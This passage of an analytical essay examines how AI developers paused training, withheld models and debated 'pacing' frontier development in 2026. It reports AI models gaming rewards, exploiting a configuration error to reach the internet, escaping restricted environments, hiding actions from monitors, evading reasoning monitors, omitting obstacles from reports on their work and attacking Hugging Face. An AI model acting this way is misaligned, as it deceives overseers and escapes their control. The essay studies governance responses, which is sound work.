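Some of Anthropic's earlier restraint looks more voluntary. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems such as cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams stopped work on most new features. No public scandal forced these steps. But the full account came out only at the end of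 August, so rivals could not have followed the full example before then.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training on 1 October.

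The public learned of the restart on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses at OpenAI during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

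A rival that had slowed down because OpenAI did would have lost three weeks before learning that the pause was over. This is the problem of hidden development that Fudenberg and Koh describe, and it arose even though OpenAI was fairly open.

A company does more than fix existing problems when it makes rules for training runs it has not yet begun. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the detailed arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and offered only early guidelines. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves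 from research to staff use, and another before release.

This is the year's strongest attempt to bind later choices. It is still a weak precedent, because OpenAI sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it, though a committee of its foundation's board may oversee these decisions. Anthropic had much the same control over its 2023 policy, and it changed the rule when the disadvantages of keeping it looked too great.

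### A model held back, and its successor

On 28 September OpenAI also announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

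This is the closest of all the cases to declining to fire a weapon. OpenAI had a new model, a release planned for October and a strong commercial motive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, which businesses may not want to buy. Ordinary quality control could therefore explain much of the decision. Reputation may have mattered too, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, although OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

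OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model and its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

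Bloomberg reports that one of GPT-6.1's faults was how it described its work to users. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so the comparison doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI withheld. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Withholding GPT-6.1 gave the company more time to work, but customers still got a more capable model before the end of the year.

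A developer also gives up less by withholding a model if it keeps using the model itself. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with help from a research version of Claude. Volunteers who maintain Lean, a program for checking proofs, said they had verified it.

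Other withheld models attract little notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. The decision may have been commercial. As with the abandoned weapons that Maas studied, outsiders have little evidence of why a developer held a model back.

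### Calls to slow down together

Many people inside the companies think that separate pauses are not enough. In late July a group of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request was for government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed.

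The letter's signatories asked for tools that would make restraint possible, but they did not commit to slowing down. The letter may still have helped. The Decoder reports that one signatory, Schulman, thought its main value was building shared awareness that companies need to coordinate. A convention in Lewis's sense depends on that kind of awareness, and a public letter is an easy way to create it.

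On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He wanted every leading developer to act as though the incident had happened to it.

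The Hugging Face attack did not compare to the horror at the start of Paul's account of nuclear restraint, but it changed what powerful people were willing to say. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

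Anthropic unilaterally offered access to evaluators, but it proposed to slow down only together with others, and Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training. This fits the lesson Anthropic had drawn in February. Its leaders still try to set examples, but they choose measures that don't make the company fall behind.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the first replies. Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit independent evaluators with similar access. The next day he said he hoped other companies would learn from OpenAI's approaches and propose their own, which is an appeal to precedent. Elon Musk, who leads a competing developer, wrote "Dario is right". Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development but started an AI company the same year, so his signature is weak evidence of what he will do.

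ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. He presumably thinks companies that look after their own safety don't need a common limit. President Trump rejected guardrails altogether, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

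Critics doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf, who accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly on the advice of the company that is winning. The Baruch Plan met similar suspicion in 1946. Such suspicion can be reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, since rivals also have to judge the effect of his plan.

American competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements among rivals. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support, whereas Altman said companies need not wait for an exemption or new legislation. One market-leading developer, quoted by the legal website Lawfare, said it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Someone who wants to join a convention would say this. Rivals who believe the statement have less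 reason to fear being left behind, but it gives none of them a reason to slow down first.

The word "pacing" also has no agreed meaning. The AI Futures Project, a research group, uses it to mean controlling when AI systems above a stated capability level are developed in a country or internationally, which an outsider could in principle check. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that evaluators confirm it. On 18 November, the day after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI wrote that it was "pacing the development and release" of its models. If a company can release its most capable model and still be pacing, nobody can tell when it has stopped pacing.

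### What governments agreed to

The American government stopped a release more completely than the companies usually did. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. The suspension showed that a developer can withdraw finished models when it has to, but Anthropic was obeying the law. Fortune also describes the administration as restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency, so other companies could learn little from the suspension about what would happen next time.

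On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Unlike the separate pledges of September, rival companies signed it jointly, and an auditor could make later restraint easier to see. But it has no legal force and concerns how companies manage themselves, so a company could comply with it while developing models as fast as it liked. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

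The United States and China had announced four days earlier that they would talk about AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help each government tell an accident from an attack. As announced, neither measure limits what either country may build, so neither government has yet had to give anything up. Agreeing to talk is therefore not evidence of restraint, though the talks could later produce a limit, as arms control talks did.

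Reputation probably played some part in both agreements, since leaders like to be seen dealing with a danger that worries the public. A signatory to the accord could lose some of that credit if an auditor found it breaking its commitments, but whether anyone would notice depends on what the auditors are allowed to publish.

### Precedents for going ahead

OpenAI's safety rules include a level called Critical for the most dangerous hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploiting them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over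 such concerns.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed hacking requests that testers had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for the older model.

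These are real improvements, and the Critical label helped bring them about. But companies now use the label to decide what to add before a release, and no longer as a reason to withhold the model. Both GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI released in November were rated Critical for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first released model rated High for the ability to improve AI systems. A developer whose model reaches the Critical level for hacking next year can point to three earlier releases at that level.

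Anthropic's withdrawn pledge has had a similar effect. In reporting OpenAI's slowdown in August, Axios mentioned the pledge and Anthropic's argument about what happens when only one developer pauses. Rivals now know that a company known for caution gave up its promise to stop, even though the promise had not yet required any sacrifice. The offer Lawfare quotes, to pause if others do, is the natural but weaker replacement.

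The resumed training runs are harder to judge. A pause may make the next one easier to order, because managers have learned that they can stop for two weeks without ruining the company, though resuming can look like a failure of restraint. OpenAI has now stopped twice after its agents escaped, and Anthropic stopped some work after its own incidents. If this continues, developers could come to expect one another to stop after an escape until they have fixed the cause. That would be a modest rule, and the company involved would still decide what counts as an escape and when it has fixed the cause.

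Exame, relaying an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people, says that by late November staff at both companies were debating a larger step, either keeping future models inside the laboratories or no longer training more advanced ones. Unreleased models at both companies were reportedly more capable than anything on sale and harder to control in internal tests. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

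Neither company had announced a general halt by 24 November. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a stage of *pre-training*, the first phase of building a model, to strengthen its security. Anthropic did not present the delay as a response to a particular accident, so the delay is a better candidate for voluntary restraint than the August pauses. But Exame does not report how long it lasted or how much it cost, so a rival has nothing definite to match.
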